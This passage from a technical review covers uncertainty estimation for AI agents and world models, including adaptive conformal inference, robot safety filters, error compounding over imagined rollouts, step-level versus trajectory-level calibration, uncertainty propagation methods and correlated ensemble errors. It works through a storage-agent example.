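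Agents found reversed effects harder to notice than replaced factors. They missed only the reversal in 17.7% of episodes and only the replacement in 4.1%. For example, an agent managing storage might discover that a volume's owner now matters but still believe that a long idle time makes deletion safe, when it now suggests that the volume is an archive.

Software agents do better when the change causes a visible problem. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that a model could solve and changed one condition the solution depended on, for example by making a folder read-only. On the first of three task sets, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53%. Telling the agents about the change recovered 72% of the loss.

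Noticing a change was often not enough for an agent to adapt. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each noticed a change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 79% of runs and Grok in only 55%. Agents that adapted poorly more often repeated the approach that had failed. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes the same behaviour in tool-using agents, which kept to their old plan and called the same tools again without checking the state of the environment. One agent mistook a new regulatory restriction for a technical fault. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) silently changed which group of tools was the most reliable during a session. Less capable models often did not use the newly reliable group, while the strongest models used it alongside the others.

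These benchmarks measure how agents behave, not whether an uncertainty signal rises before a harmful action. The storage agent would have less evidence than most of the agents tested, because the changed delete command still reports success.

A developer can make some concept shifts visible by giving the agent more information. If the model's input includes the software version and the current documentation for the delete command, a software update changes the input in a way that a detector can pick up. *Nothing to Disagree About* makes the related recommendation that anyone planning to rely on a model's uncertainty first establish that the model can identify the relevant property from the inputs it actually uses.

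The agent can also repeat a test whose earlier result it knows. In *AdaExploreBench*, agents that repeated more of their old test cases after the change were somewhat better at identifying what had changed (rank correlation 0.37 within models). Forcing agents to run more tests also increased the number of repeats but did not improve their decisions, so the benefit probably depends on choosing an informative test and comparing the results. For example, the storage agent could delete an empty volume and check whether it appears in the recycle bin.

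## Can error bounds adapt while the agent acts?

An agent can measure its prediction error after each action by comparing the result with its forecast. On the slippery floor, that error about doubled while ensemble disagreement fell. Adaptive conformal inference uses the error to widen or narrow the agent's prediction sets after every step. Over a long run, the sets miss the true outcome at close to a chosen rate, even if conditions change. In robot tests from 2026, bounds of this kind prevented failures that an ensemble did not detect. But the agent learns the error only after it acts, so the method can't warn it about an irreversible first action.

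### Updating the bound after each step

Ordinary conformal prediction sets its threshold once, from past errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the threshold move. The developer chooses a target miss rate α. The method keeps its own working rate αₜ, which starts at α, and repeats three steps:

1. It builds a set just wide enough that a share αₜ of the past errors would have fallen outside it.
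2. The agent acts and observes the outcome. The value errₜ is 1 if the outcome was outside the set and 0 if it was inside.
3. The working rate changes to αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ), where λ controls the speed of adaptation.

A miss lowers αₜ, so the next set is wider. A hit raises αₜ slightly, so the next set is narrower.

Suppose the storage agent copies volumes one after another and predicts how long each copy will take. Its past errors are spread evenly between 0 and 100 minutes, so the error bound at step t is 100 × (1 − αₜ) minutes. The table uses α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. For simplicity, the record of past errors stays fixed.

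| Copy | αₜ | Bound | Observed error | Result | Next αₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 80 min | 40 min | hit | 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 79 min | 85 min | miss | 0.21 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 83 min | 90 min | miss | 0.17 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 87 min | 50 min | hit | 0.13 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.14 |

The bound for the fifth copy is 86 minutes. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01, so αₜ stays level only when one outcome in five is a miss, which is the target miss rate.

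### Why the long-run rate needs no assumption about the data

After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT). With the numbers above, that is 17/T, or 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of outcomes, because it follows from the update rule alone:

1. If αₜ drops to 0 or below, the set includes every possible outcome. It can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ reaches 1, the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore never goes below −λ or above 1 + λ.
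2. Adding up all the updates shows that the total change in αₜ is λ times the difference between the expected number of misses, αT, and the actual number.
3. The total change can't exceed max(α, 1 − α) + λ. Dividing by λ limits the difference in the number of misses, and dividing by T limits the difference in the rate.

This result doesn't limit when the misses occur. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, notes that long-run calibration doesn't imply coverage at each forecast or in every short window. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that the sets may not be useful either. A method that listed every possible outcome four times out of five and no outcome the fifth time would have 80% coverage.

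Misses are especially likely to cluster when conditions change, because the sets widen only after a miss. If every copy suddenly ran more than 100 minutes late, the agent in the example would have five misses in a row before αₜ reached 0. A run of hits before the change would lead to more misses. Thirty hits in a row, for example, would raise αₜ from 0.2 to 0.5 and shrink the bound to 50 minutes, and αₜ would then take 13 misses to reach 0.

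Some of this movement only corrects for luck. Suppose conditions never change and each set has exactly a 20% chance of missing. After 10,000 steps, the number of misses will typically differ from 2,000 by about 40, but the update rule allows a difference of at most 17, so it has to widen or narrow sets that have nothing wrong with them. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that any method must make such unneeded adjustments if its miss rate has to approach the target faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. With a looser limit, a method can use ordinary conformal sets and override them only when the running count of misses is about to break the limit. The bounds are then steadier in stable conditions, but a longer run of misses is possible after a change.

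### Judging safety by the worst case inside the bound

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, apply adaptive conformal inference to robots. Like UNISafe, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters*, their safety filter uses a safety value learned inside a world model to decide when a fallback policy should take over. A low value means danger. If the world model is too optimistic, the safety value will be too, so the filter corrects for the model's recent errors at each step:

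1. It converts the new camera images into a latent state and measures the distance between that state and the one the world model predicted. This distance is the observed latent error.
2. Adaptive conformal inference uses the errors so far to set a radius.
3. The world model predicts the next latent state for the proposed action.
4. The filter searches within the radius around that prediction for the latent state with the lowest safety value.
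5. If the lowest value is below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over.

When the world model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. After large errors, the radius grows, and the filter allows for a similar error in the most dangerous direction on the next prediction. The radius is capped because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible. The filter uses this maximum at the start of a run, when there are few past errors from which to set the radius.

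The upper limit weakens the guarantee, because no update can prevent a miss when the error is larger than the maximum radius. Cao and Bansal therefore choose the maximum from past runs and have to assume that the new run is exchangeable with them. For their simulated robot arm, the method guarantees that in at least 95% of runs, the error exceeds the radius in at most 30% of steps, plus the 17/T term. For their real arm, the figures are 75% of runs and 45% of steps. The guarantee covers only the latent error. The safety value comes from the same imperfect world model, so a dangerous state inside the radius may be rated as safe. Cao and Bansal state that the method does not formally guarantee safety.

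### A slippery patch, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal first tested their new filter on a simulated car with a slippery patch that made it move 50% faster than in the training data. When the car entered the patch, ensemble disagreement barely changed and stayed below UNISafe's alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across positions and headings, disagreement was not noticeably different in the patch than elsewhere. The observed latent error rose sharply when the car entered the patch, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

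A third filter, ACoFi, also adapts during a run, but it responds to inconsistencies in the model's value estimates. Its signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, and the car crashed. The value function had been trained on the same wrong world model, so its estimates were consistent with that model's predictions.

In a larger simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other filters'. The researchers then created a mismatch by changing how much time each step of the world model represented, or by giving the model old camera images. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures.

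UNISafe achieved this by repeatedly classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the fallback policy, so many episodes stalled before the task was finished. The ensemble that had missed the slippery patch raised too many alarms here, possibly because the arm's movements and camera views were more complex. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished after the mismatch, partly because the arm's main policy had not been trained to resume after an interruption. Which filter is better depends on how much harm a failure does. An unfinished task can be tried again, so for an agent that might destroy a database, frequent stalling could be acceptable if it means fewer failures.

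In the hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers recorded 120 runs, half of them failures, and replayed each run once with each of four filters.

| Condition | Result on runs that would have failed |
|---|---|
| Same as training | All four filters rescued many runs |
| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the pan | The new filter and UNISafe rescued many; the other two rescued few |
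| Camera images ten steps old | The best of the other filters rescued half as many as the new one |

Recorded actions continue regardless of what the robot sees, so this replay test couldn't show stalling, UNISafe's main drawback. The test with old images also shows that observed error measures any mismatch between prediction and camera, whether the fault is in the world model or the camera feed. For a safety filter that is probably an advantage, since either fault is a reason for caution. Searching for the worst case raised computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 available at the arm's 15 steps per second.

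### Bounds set before acting

Other researchers calibrate error bounds in advance, so a planner can reject a dangerous plan before taking any step. But this requires stronger assumptions about how the new situation resembles the old ones.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the latent error at every step of a plan. A network predicts which directions the error is likely to take, and conformal prediction bounds its size. To cover a plan of T steps with probability 1 − δ, each step is allowed a miss rate of δ/T. A ten-step plan with 90% coverage therefore needs 99% coverage per step, which takes at least 99 calibration cases. The planner then computes a tube around the plan that contains all the latent states that errors within these bounds could lead to. It requires the tube to avoid states that a learned checker marks as forbidden.

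In one simulated task, a gripper had to move a cube without rising above 9 centimetres. The planner stayed within the limit in 94% of trials with the error margins, and in 31% with the same constraint but no margins. In a rope task, it avoided the obstacle in 100% of trials with the margins and 69% without them, but reached the goal slightly less often with them. The theorem covers only the latent error. A separately calibrated threshold limits how often the checker accepts a forbidden state.

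*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) bounds errors in a vehicle's predicted motion. It converts predicted latent states into positions and headings, and uses 1,000 recorded drives to calibrate a bound on the largest error over the whole plan. It accepts each further part of a plan only if the vehicle could then stop safely from anywhere within the error bound. In 288 simulated parking trials, the vehicle never hit anything, left the area or jackknifed, though this result is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%. Without the shield, 34% of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe. Some trials were also unsafe when the shield ignored prediction error.

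The guarantee behind those trials assumes that the chosen plan is exchangeable with the calibration drives, and planning may break that assumption. The calibration drives followed recorded actions, but the planner compares hundreds of candidate plans and tends to choose those that look best. A plan can look good because the model is wrong about it, so errors may be larger on chosen plans than on recorded drives. *JEPA-Shield* states that its bound doesn't hold for all candidates at once, which is why it needs the assumption.

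A bound can also apply directly to a failure label. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice. They recorded 50 spills and chose a threshold on the predicted chance of failure so that a filter would let through about 12% of spills. They could collect enough spills because spilling rice does little harm. In new trials with a full bottle, the robot spilled rice 14% of the time.

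The guarantee held even when the model had too little information, but the robot became very cautious. A robot with only a camera couldn't tell whether the bottle was full. Its threshold was a 2% predicted chance of failure, and it poured from an empty bottle, which is harmless, in only 18% of trials. With a touch sensor, the threshold was 24%, and the robot poured in 60% of trials.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, calibrate the predicted chance that a vehicle will still be safe some time later. They group similar predictions and, for each group, bound the gap between the average predicted chance and the share of cases that turn out safe. In their three tests, the bounds averaged 4 to 9 percentage points and held 96 to 99% of the time, against a target of 95%. The bounds don't apply to individual cases, so a group with an average predicted chance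 of 90% can match its forecast closely and still include a car about to leave the track.

| Work | What the bound covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Bansal | How often the latent error exceeds the radius | The new run is exchangeable with calibration runs |
| Nath and colleagues | Latent error throughout a plan | Errors under the planner are exchangeable with calibration errors |
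| *JEPA-Shield* | Position and heading throughout a plan | The chosen plan is exchangeable with recorded drives; obstacles stay still and the map of them is cautious |
| Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy | The share of spills that the filter lets through | New spills are exchangeable with the 50 recorded ones |
| Mao and colleagues | The average error of a group of safety chances | All runs are independent and come from the same distribution |

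### When the agent changes its own policy

An agent can break these assumptions by acting on its new bounds. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that predicts a pedestrian's path and stays outside a safety radius around it. While the car keeps far away, the pedestrian walks almost as predicted, so calibration gives a small radius. The car then drives closer, the pedestrian steps aside, and the small radius no longer covers the pedestrian's path.

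Their repair is to recalibrate after each change of policy and add a margin for the effect of the next change. Let q be the radius that the latest data supports, r the current radius and r′ the next one. The developer needs a number κ that limits how much the prediction error can grow for each metre of change in the radius. The next radius must then satisfy:

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

When the radius is shrinking, the smallest solution for the next radius is r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ), where r is the current radius and q is the radius the data support. In a simulation of a drone flying among five others, r started at 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres, and it fell to about 1 metre over further rounds.

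In the pedestrian simulation, coverage with recalibration but no margin dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds, then recovered. With the margin, it stayed at the 90% target. The drones stayed safe under every rule, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The repair requires a first radius that is already safe, fresh data after every change (1,000 runs per round in the pedestrian simulation), and a reliable value of κ.

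For a storage agent, there may be no useful κ. The repair assumes that a small change in policy has a small effect, but a small change that leads the agent to delete one more volume may destroy all its backups. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need κ, because its long-run miss rate holds whatever the agent does, but it limits only the average number of misses.

### Errors that arrive too late

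Observed error works as a warning when a failure develops over several steps. The car slid for some distance before it reached the obstacle, and a vase tilts before it falls. At 15 steps per second, five misses in a row take only a third of a second, which may leave time to recover.

Before its first deletion, the storage agent may have listed volumes and read their activity logs, with results close to what it predicted. Those accurate predictions narrow its error bounds. Its prediction for deleting the backup volume also counts as accurate until the monthly job fails a week later, producing the first large error. At ten deletions a day, the agent will have deleted about 70 more volumes by then. Even if the damage were visible immediately, the wider bound would apply only to the next volume, because deleting a volume is a single step.

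If the agent starts with the widest bound, as Cao and Bansal do, it could ask before its first deletion, but that caution comes from earlier calibration, not from anything the agent has observed. The developer can sometimes make the error show up sooner by splitting the action into steps. If the agent disconnects the volume and waits a month before deleting it, the backup job will fail while the files still exist.

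## How does uncertainty grow over an imagined plan?

An agent can use the outcome of each action to correct its error bounds. While it only imagines a plan, it has no real outcomes to use and each prediction depends on the one before it, so uncertainty about the result should usually grow with the length of the plan. The available uncertainty signals often don't grow with it. In one 2026 experiment, ensemble disagreement fell while the error rose.

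### Why errors compound

In a rollout, the predicted state after the first step becomes the world model's input for the second. An error in that state carries over, and each new prediction adds an error of its own:

eₜ₊₁ = a × eₜ + ε

Here eₜ is the error after t steps, ε is the new error at each step, and a is the factor by which the environment enlarges or shrinks the existing error at each step. Suppose the storage agent schedules ten jobs one after another, and its forecast for each job is one minute too short. If the delay carries over unchanged (a = 1), its forecast of when the last job ends is 10 minutes too early. If late jobs slow down the ones behind them, so that the delay grows by 20% per job (a = 1.2), the forecast is 26 minutes too early. If gaps in the schedule absorb 20% of the delay each time (a = 0.8), the forecast is 4.5 minutes too early, and the error would never exceed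 5 minutes however many jobs were added.

The new error ε can also grow, because a wrong prediction may describe a state that never occurs. For example, after a few steps the model might predict a server with a full disk and no warnings in its log. The training records contain no such server, so the model has little basis for predicting what it will do next.

### Carrying several futures forward

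A planner with an ensemble can use one model for the whole of each imagined trajectory, a form of trajectory sampling that PETS can also use. Suppose a 100-gigabyte backup sits on a 250-gigabyte volume, and the agent wants to know whether it will still fit after a year. Three world models predict that the backup will grow by 0%, 5% and 10% a month. After one month, their forecasts are 100, 105 and 110 gigabytes, with a standard deviation of 4. After twelve months, they are 100, 180 and 314, so the backup outgrows the volume in one of the three forecasts.

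The table compares this with other ways of combining the same three models. The methods that use monthly standard deviations restart all three models from their average forecast each month.

| Method | Standard deviation after 12 months |
|---|---|
| Each trajectory keeps one model throughout | 88 GB |
| Add up the monthly standard deviations | 65 GB |
| Each trajectory picks a model at random every month | 24 GB |
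| Add up the monthly variances and take the square root | 19 GB |
| Report only the last month's standard deviation | 7 GB |

A model that overestimates the growth rate makes the same mistake every month, so its errors accumulate in one direction. Adding the monthly variances assumes that errors in different months are independent, which is reasonable for network faults but not for a wrong growth rate. If the models also predict how much outcomes vary by chance, the planner can simulate several trajectories with each model and use the variance split to separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance.

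Singh found the same effect when testing a four-legged robot's world model. The predictors' disagreement was closer to the size of the errors when each predictor continued from its own output instead of from the average, but it was still too small.

### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated plan

Language models usually give a confidence score for each step instead of a spread of trajectories, and developers often multiply these scores to judge the whole plan. If a plan works only when all ten of its step predictions are right, and each has a well-calibrated 95% chance of being right, multiplying gives the plan about a 60% chance of working.

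| How the errors are linked | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| They always occur together | 95% |
| They are independent | 60% |
| They never occur together | 50% |

The step scores are the same in all three cases, so the agent can't tell from them which case applies. If all ten predictions are about deletions and depend on the same backup schedule, which the agent hasn't read, the errors will probably occur together. The expected number of wrong predictions is 0.5 in every case, but if the errors are fully linked, there is a 5% chance that all ten predictions are wrong. The agent could then delete every copy of a backup in a single run.

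The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives a formal version. Confidence is calibrated at the step level if steps with a stated confidence of p succeed a share p of the time. It is calibrated at the trajectory level if, at each step number separately, runs with a stated chance r of eventual success do succeed a share r of the time. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes:

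chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The survey proves that calibrated confidence in each step does not imply calibrated confidence in the whole plan, using an example where one coin flip decides both steps. If both steps succeed on heads, the plan works half the time, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it never works. In both cases, 50% confidence is calibrated for each step, and multiplying gives 25% for the plan.

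Multiplying the steps' success probabilities gives the exact chance that every step succeeds if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. But a developer can estimate these probabilities only from runs that are still free of errors. If each step succeeds independently 95% of the time, about 60 of 100 runs are still error-free after ten steps and about 8 after fifty. The product is also the plan's chance of success only if one failed step ruins the plan, which is false for an agent that can retry a failed command.

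If a plan must come with a guarantee, the planner can prepare for the worst case instead. *Pixels to Proofs* does this by allowing each step only a fraction of the plan's total miss rate.

### Confidence over 50 real steps

The survey also measured how agents' confidence changes during real runs. After every step, the agent stated its chance of completing the task. The survey's measure, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), groups statements from all steps by the stated chance, compares the average chance in each group with the share of runs that succeeded, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

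Pooling predictions from different steps can hide errors. Suppose agents state a 60% chance of success 100 times at early steps and 100 times at late steps, and 80 of the early cases and 40 of the late ones succeed. Overall, 120 of 200 succeed, or 60%, so the TC-ECE is zero even though the early estimates are 20 percentage points too low and the late ones 20 points too high. The survey therefore recommends also reporting the signed gap between the stated chance and the success rate at each step.

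The agents either answered questions by searching encyclopedia articles, with at most six steps, or did household tasks in a text simulator, with at most 50. In the next table, the gap is the stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. The last column compares the agent's confidence with a baseline based only on the number of steps taken so far.

| Task and model | Early gap | Late gap | Better at ranking runs |
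|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen2.5-32B | −10 | +29 | No clear difference |
| Questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +25 | +61 | Stated confidence |
| Household, Qwen3.5-9B | −12 | +42 | Step counter |
| Household, Llama-3.1-8B | +30 | +83 | Step counter |

Every model was overconfident late in its runs, although Gemini's late gap comes from only 13 statements. For Qwen2.5-32B, a correction fitted to all the steps together reduced the pooled TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, close to a perfect score of 0, but left the late gaps almost unchanged.

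On the household tasks, the step counter had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.29, worse than chance, for Llama. Successful runs tended to finish early, so a run still going at step 45 would probably fail, but the agents didn't lower their stated confidence enough to reflect this. The counter was useless for Gemini because nearly all its runs were short.

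In the household simulator, a planning program could also label each step by checking whether the action moved the agent further from its goal. After 20 steps, 62% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs were free of such mistakes, but multiplying the steps' average success rates, which assumes that mistakes are independent, gives only 49%. After 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%. Mistakes were therefore linked, partly because some tasks were harder than others, but a weaker link remained among runs of the same task.

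Linked mistakes can make the product of an agent's confidence scores too low, but overconfidence can make it too high by inflating each score. In chains of four school mathematics or trivia questions, calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 per answer to 0.36–0.53 when the survey multiplied the agent's scores.

In runs where Qwen3.5-9B made a mistake, the first one came about a third of the way through on average, and the model's average confidence in that action was 86%. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to a position as close to the goal as before, but only 10% of them succeeded, because the agent had used too many steps undoing the damage. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as when a storage agent permanently deletes the wrong volume.

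### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

An agent is sometimes certain about its current step only because it made an arbitrary choice earlier. Suppose a user asks it to delete the "old" volume, which could mean the one created long ago or the one long unused. The agent is equally likely to pick either reading, and each points to a different volume. Once it has picked one, it has no doubt about which volume to delete, even though it had a 50% chance of choosing the other.

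Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate these two parts. If x is the task and yₜ the decision at step t, then:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σᵢ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The first term is the entropy that remains once the earlier decisions are known. The sum is the inherited part, which adds up the mutual information between the current decision and each earlier one. In the example, the first term is 0 bits and the inherited part is 1 bit. The formula assumes the environment always responds the same way to the same decisions, so it leaves out chance events such as network faults.

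An exact calculation would require exploring every branch the agent might take. UProp uses samples instead:

1. The agent samples ten possible decisions for the current step.
2. It picks one of them at random, according to their probabilities, carries it out and moves to the next step.
3. When the task ends, it starts again, until it has ten complete trajectories.
4. The method estimates how much uncertainty each step inherits from how far the sampled alternatives at earlier steps differ from the decisions the agent took.
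5. It adds up both parts over the steps, corrects for the length of the trajectory and averages over the ten trajectories.

The estimate in step 4 is a rough shortcut because it compares the wording of the alternatives without checking whether a different choice would have changed the later decision. Two commands with the same effect but different wording therefore count as uncertainty, which carries over to the next step.

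Duan and colleagues tested five models on tasks in a Linux system. UProp predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best alternative, which averaged ordinary entropy over the steps. On questions that need several facts, UProp scored 0.628 and the best alternative 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part of the uncertainty lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 percentage points. Its share of the total grew as the trajectories went on, and it usually made up most of the uncertainty after the first few steps.

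A long run can contain many earlier decisions that have no bearing on the current one. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, try to select the ones that matter. Their method, RUPA, turns a run into a graph whose nodes are the agent's steps, tool calls and results. Links connect the current step to earlier ones that it repeats, continues or responds to. The inherited uncertainty is mainly a weighted average of the scores P of the linked nodes:

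inherited uncertainty = Σ wᵢPᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A link to the previous step has a basic strength of 0.35, a link to an error message 0.85 and a link to a repeated action 0.95. A link's weight shrinks by 20% for each further step back. Suppose the previous step has an uncertainty score of 0.2, and a command that failed three steps ago has a score of 0.9. If both links are equally reliable, the weights are 0.35 and 0.85 × 0.8² = 0.544, and the inherited uncertainty is the weighted average of the two scores, 0.63. A method that looked only at the previous step would inherit 0.2. RUPA then adds the entropy of the current step, a measure of how far the agent has strayed from its goal, and a fading average of all earlier scores.

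RUPA had the highest average AUROC across three sets of agent tasks for each of six models. With MiniMax-M2.7 it scored 0.718, compared with 0.694 for the best earlier method and 0.669 for UProp. Replacing the links with random ones lowered the score to 0.681, so much of the gain came from the choice of links. The choice of model affected AUROC more than the choice of method did, since RUPA's average ranged from 0.577 with GPT-OSS-120B to 0.861 with Gemma4-31B.

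RUPA also helped an agent choose actions. At each step, the agent sampled several actions and took the one with the lowest score. On a set of command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 21.3% of the time with this method, compared with 10.5% when it chose at random.

A single score shows that an earlier conclusion was doubtful but not what the alternatives were. In Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, a trained reader first estimates the risk that an answer is wrong. It keeps probabilities for four levels of risk and updates them with the model's activations at each step. A second component passes on the possible answers, each with a weight and a compressed copy of the activations behind it. When new evidence arrives, LProp can revise the weights:

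new weight ∝ ((1 − α) × inherited weight + α × weight from the evidence) × e^ρ

Small trained networks produce α and ρ. Suppose an earlier step passed on 80% for "nothing breaks" and 20% for "job fails", and the prediction based only on a newly found log entry is 40% and 60%. With α = 0.5, the mixture is 60% and 40%. If the correction e^ρ is 1 for "nothing breaks" and 3 for "job fails", the weights become 0.6 and 1.2, which normalize to 33% and 67%.

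LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85, while UProp's ranged from 0.45 to 0.65. LProp also used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average. The comparison somewhat favours LProp, because its components were trained on labelled examples of each kind of question, which UProp doesn't need. The two methods were also scored on different sets of mistakes, because LProp revises the answers. Like a probe, LProp needs access to the model's activations and may need retraining when the model changes.

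The tests of UProp, RUPA and LProp covered agents' decisions or answers, but did not measure whether the uncertainty signal tracks errors in an imagined rollout. Some of the evidence these methods use would also be missing there. RUPA, for example, gives heavy weight to error messages, which appear in an imagined plan only if the world model predicts them.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

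Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested imagined rollouts directly. They studied two versions of the latent world model in Dreamer, an agent that learns its behaviour from its own rollouts. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained each version five times on each of four simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure run.
2. They trained five small networks to predict the next latent state, and used the disagreement among them as the uncertainty signal.
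3. They started 50-step rollouts from the situations with the lowest disagreement, which they treated as familiar, and from those with the highest, which they treated as unfamiliar.
4. They ran the same actions in the simulator and measured the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the body. A decoder trained with the world model recovered the predicted positions from its latent states.

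| Starting situation | Error over the rollout | Disagreement over the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Grew | Stayed low |
| Unfamiliar | Grew | Started high, then quickly fell to the familiar level |

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the world model pulls imagined states towards regions well covered by its training data. If a running figure starts in an awkward posture, for example, the model may soon predict a normal stride, even though the real figure would fall. The five networks were trained on plenty of data about normal strides, so their predictions agree. In plots of the latent states, rollouts from unfamiliar starts did join the main paths of familiar ones, although the researchers call this an observation, not a definitive finding. By contrast, when an ensemble predicted body readings instead of latent states on a similar running task, its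 rollouts became unstable and its disagreement was high.

Selection may explain part of the fall in disagreement. The researchers picked the unfamiliar starts because disagreement there was extreme, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But selection can't explain why disagreement stayed low from the familiar starts while the error grew.

The imagined rollouts also overestimated reward. A trained agent is doing well in most of its familiar states, so a rollout that drifts towards them looks successful. A planner would then calculate a high reward and low disagreement for a plan that fails in reality, and a penalty based on disagreement would hardly lower the plan's score.

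An agent could keep the highest disagreement seen so far, or end the rollout when disagreement crosses a threshold, as the HALT state does. Either would preserve the early warning from an unfamiliar start, but neither would help with a familiar start, where disagreement never rises. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how such models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone can't fix it.

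A language world model might have a similar problem. Asked to imagine the month after the deletion of a backup volume, it could still write "backup completed", the log line it has seen most often. Repeated samples might all contain that line. Berger and colleagues tested only Dreamer's type of model on simple simulated bodies, so this is a guess.

In the Push-T study, whose latent world model used frozen image features, disagreement kept growing over longer rollouts instead of falling. But it ranked errors less accurately over those rollouts than one step ahead, so growing disagreement can still be a poor way to separate good long plans from bad ones.

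### Training uncertainty to grow with the horizon

In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) first train a world model on videos without recorded actions, in which the same opening frames could lead to many futures. An ensemble predicts frames at randomly chosen distances ahead, and an extra loss term pushes the predicted variance to increase with that distance. After further training for control, the model did better than earlier methods on three groups of simulated tasks.

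Better control is only indirect evidence that the variance tracks errors. Errors usually grow as predictions reach further ahead, so a variance trained to grow will correlate with them even if it contains no more information than the number of steps. A developer could test for this by comparing variance with error among predictions the same number of steps ahead. Only this comparison matters when an agent chooses between two ten-step plans, because the number of steps is the same for both.

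### Shorter rollouts

A simpler remedy is to stop the rollout before its errors become large. A planner that replans after every action, as PETS does, can limit each rollout to a few steps. When training a policy, a developer can start many short rollouts from recorded real states instead of running one long rollout. Berger and colleagues' experiment supports this approach. When their model received a new camera image before each prediction, its errors stayed small from familiar starts and shrank from unfamiliar ones, and it predicted rewards accurately.

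But a short rollout can't include harm that happens after it ends. If each imagined step is one command, a five-step rollout of the storage plan ends minutes after the deletion, long before the backup job fails. The agent could instead predict the system's state a month ahead in a single step, which avoids feeding one prediction into the next. Training the world model to do this would require records that connect a deletion with what happened a month later, which a probe for delayed harm would also need.

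## Why do separate estimates sometimes agree on the same wrong prediction?

Comparing several estimates can't reveal the part of their errors that they share. A shorter rollout gives errors fewer steps to build up, but it can't remove an error that every estimate contains from the first step. Language models from different companies share many mistakes, and two large studies from 2025 found that more accurate models err more alike. Planning makes this worse, because an agent that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to find actions whose outcomes its model overestimates.

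### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose five world models predict how long a backup job will run. Each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. When ρ is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part shifts all five predictions equally, so it cancels when the agent compares them. If disagreement is the sample variance of the predictions, then:

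expected disagreement = (1 − ρ)σ²

If the typical error is 20 minutes and the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.9, the variance among the predictions is a tenth of the error variance. The predictions then have a spread of about 6 minutes, while each is wrong by about 20. For the four-legged robot's world model, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 to match the size of the errors after one step. If shared error were the only reason for that gap, ρ would be about 0.98.

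Averaging the predictions of M models doesn't remove the shared part either:

variance of the average's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

If the errors of five models have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.6, the error variance of their average prediction is 68% of a single model's, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring it below 60%.

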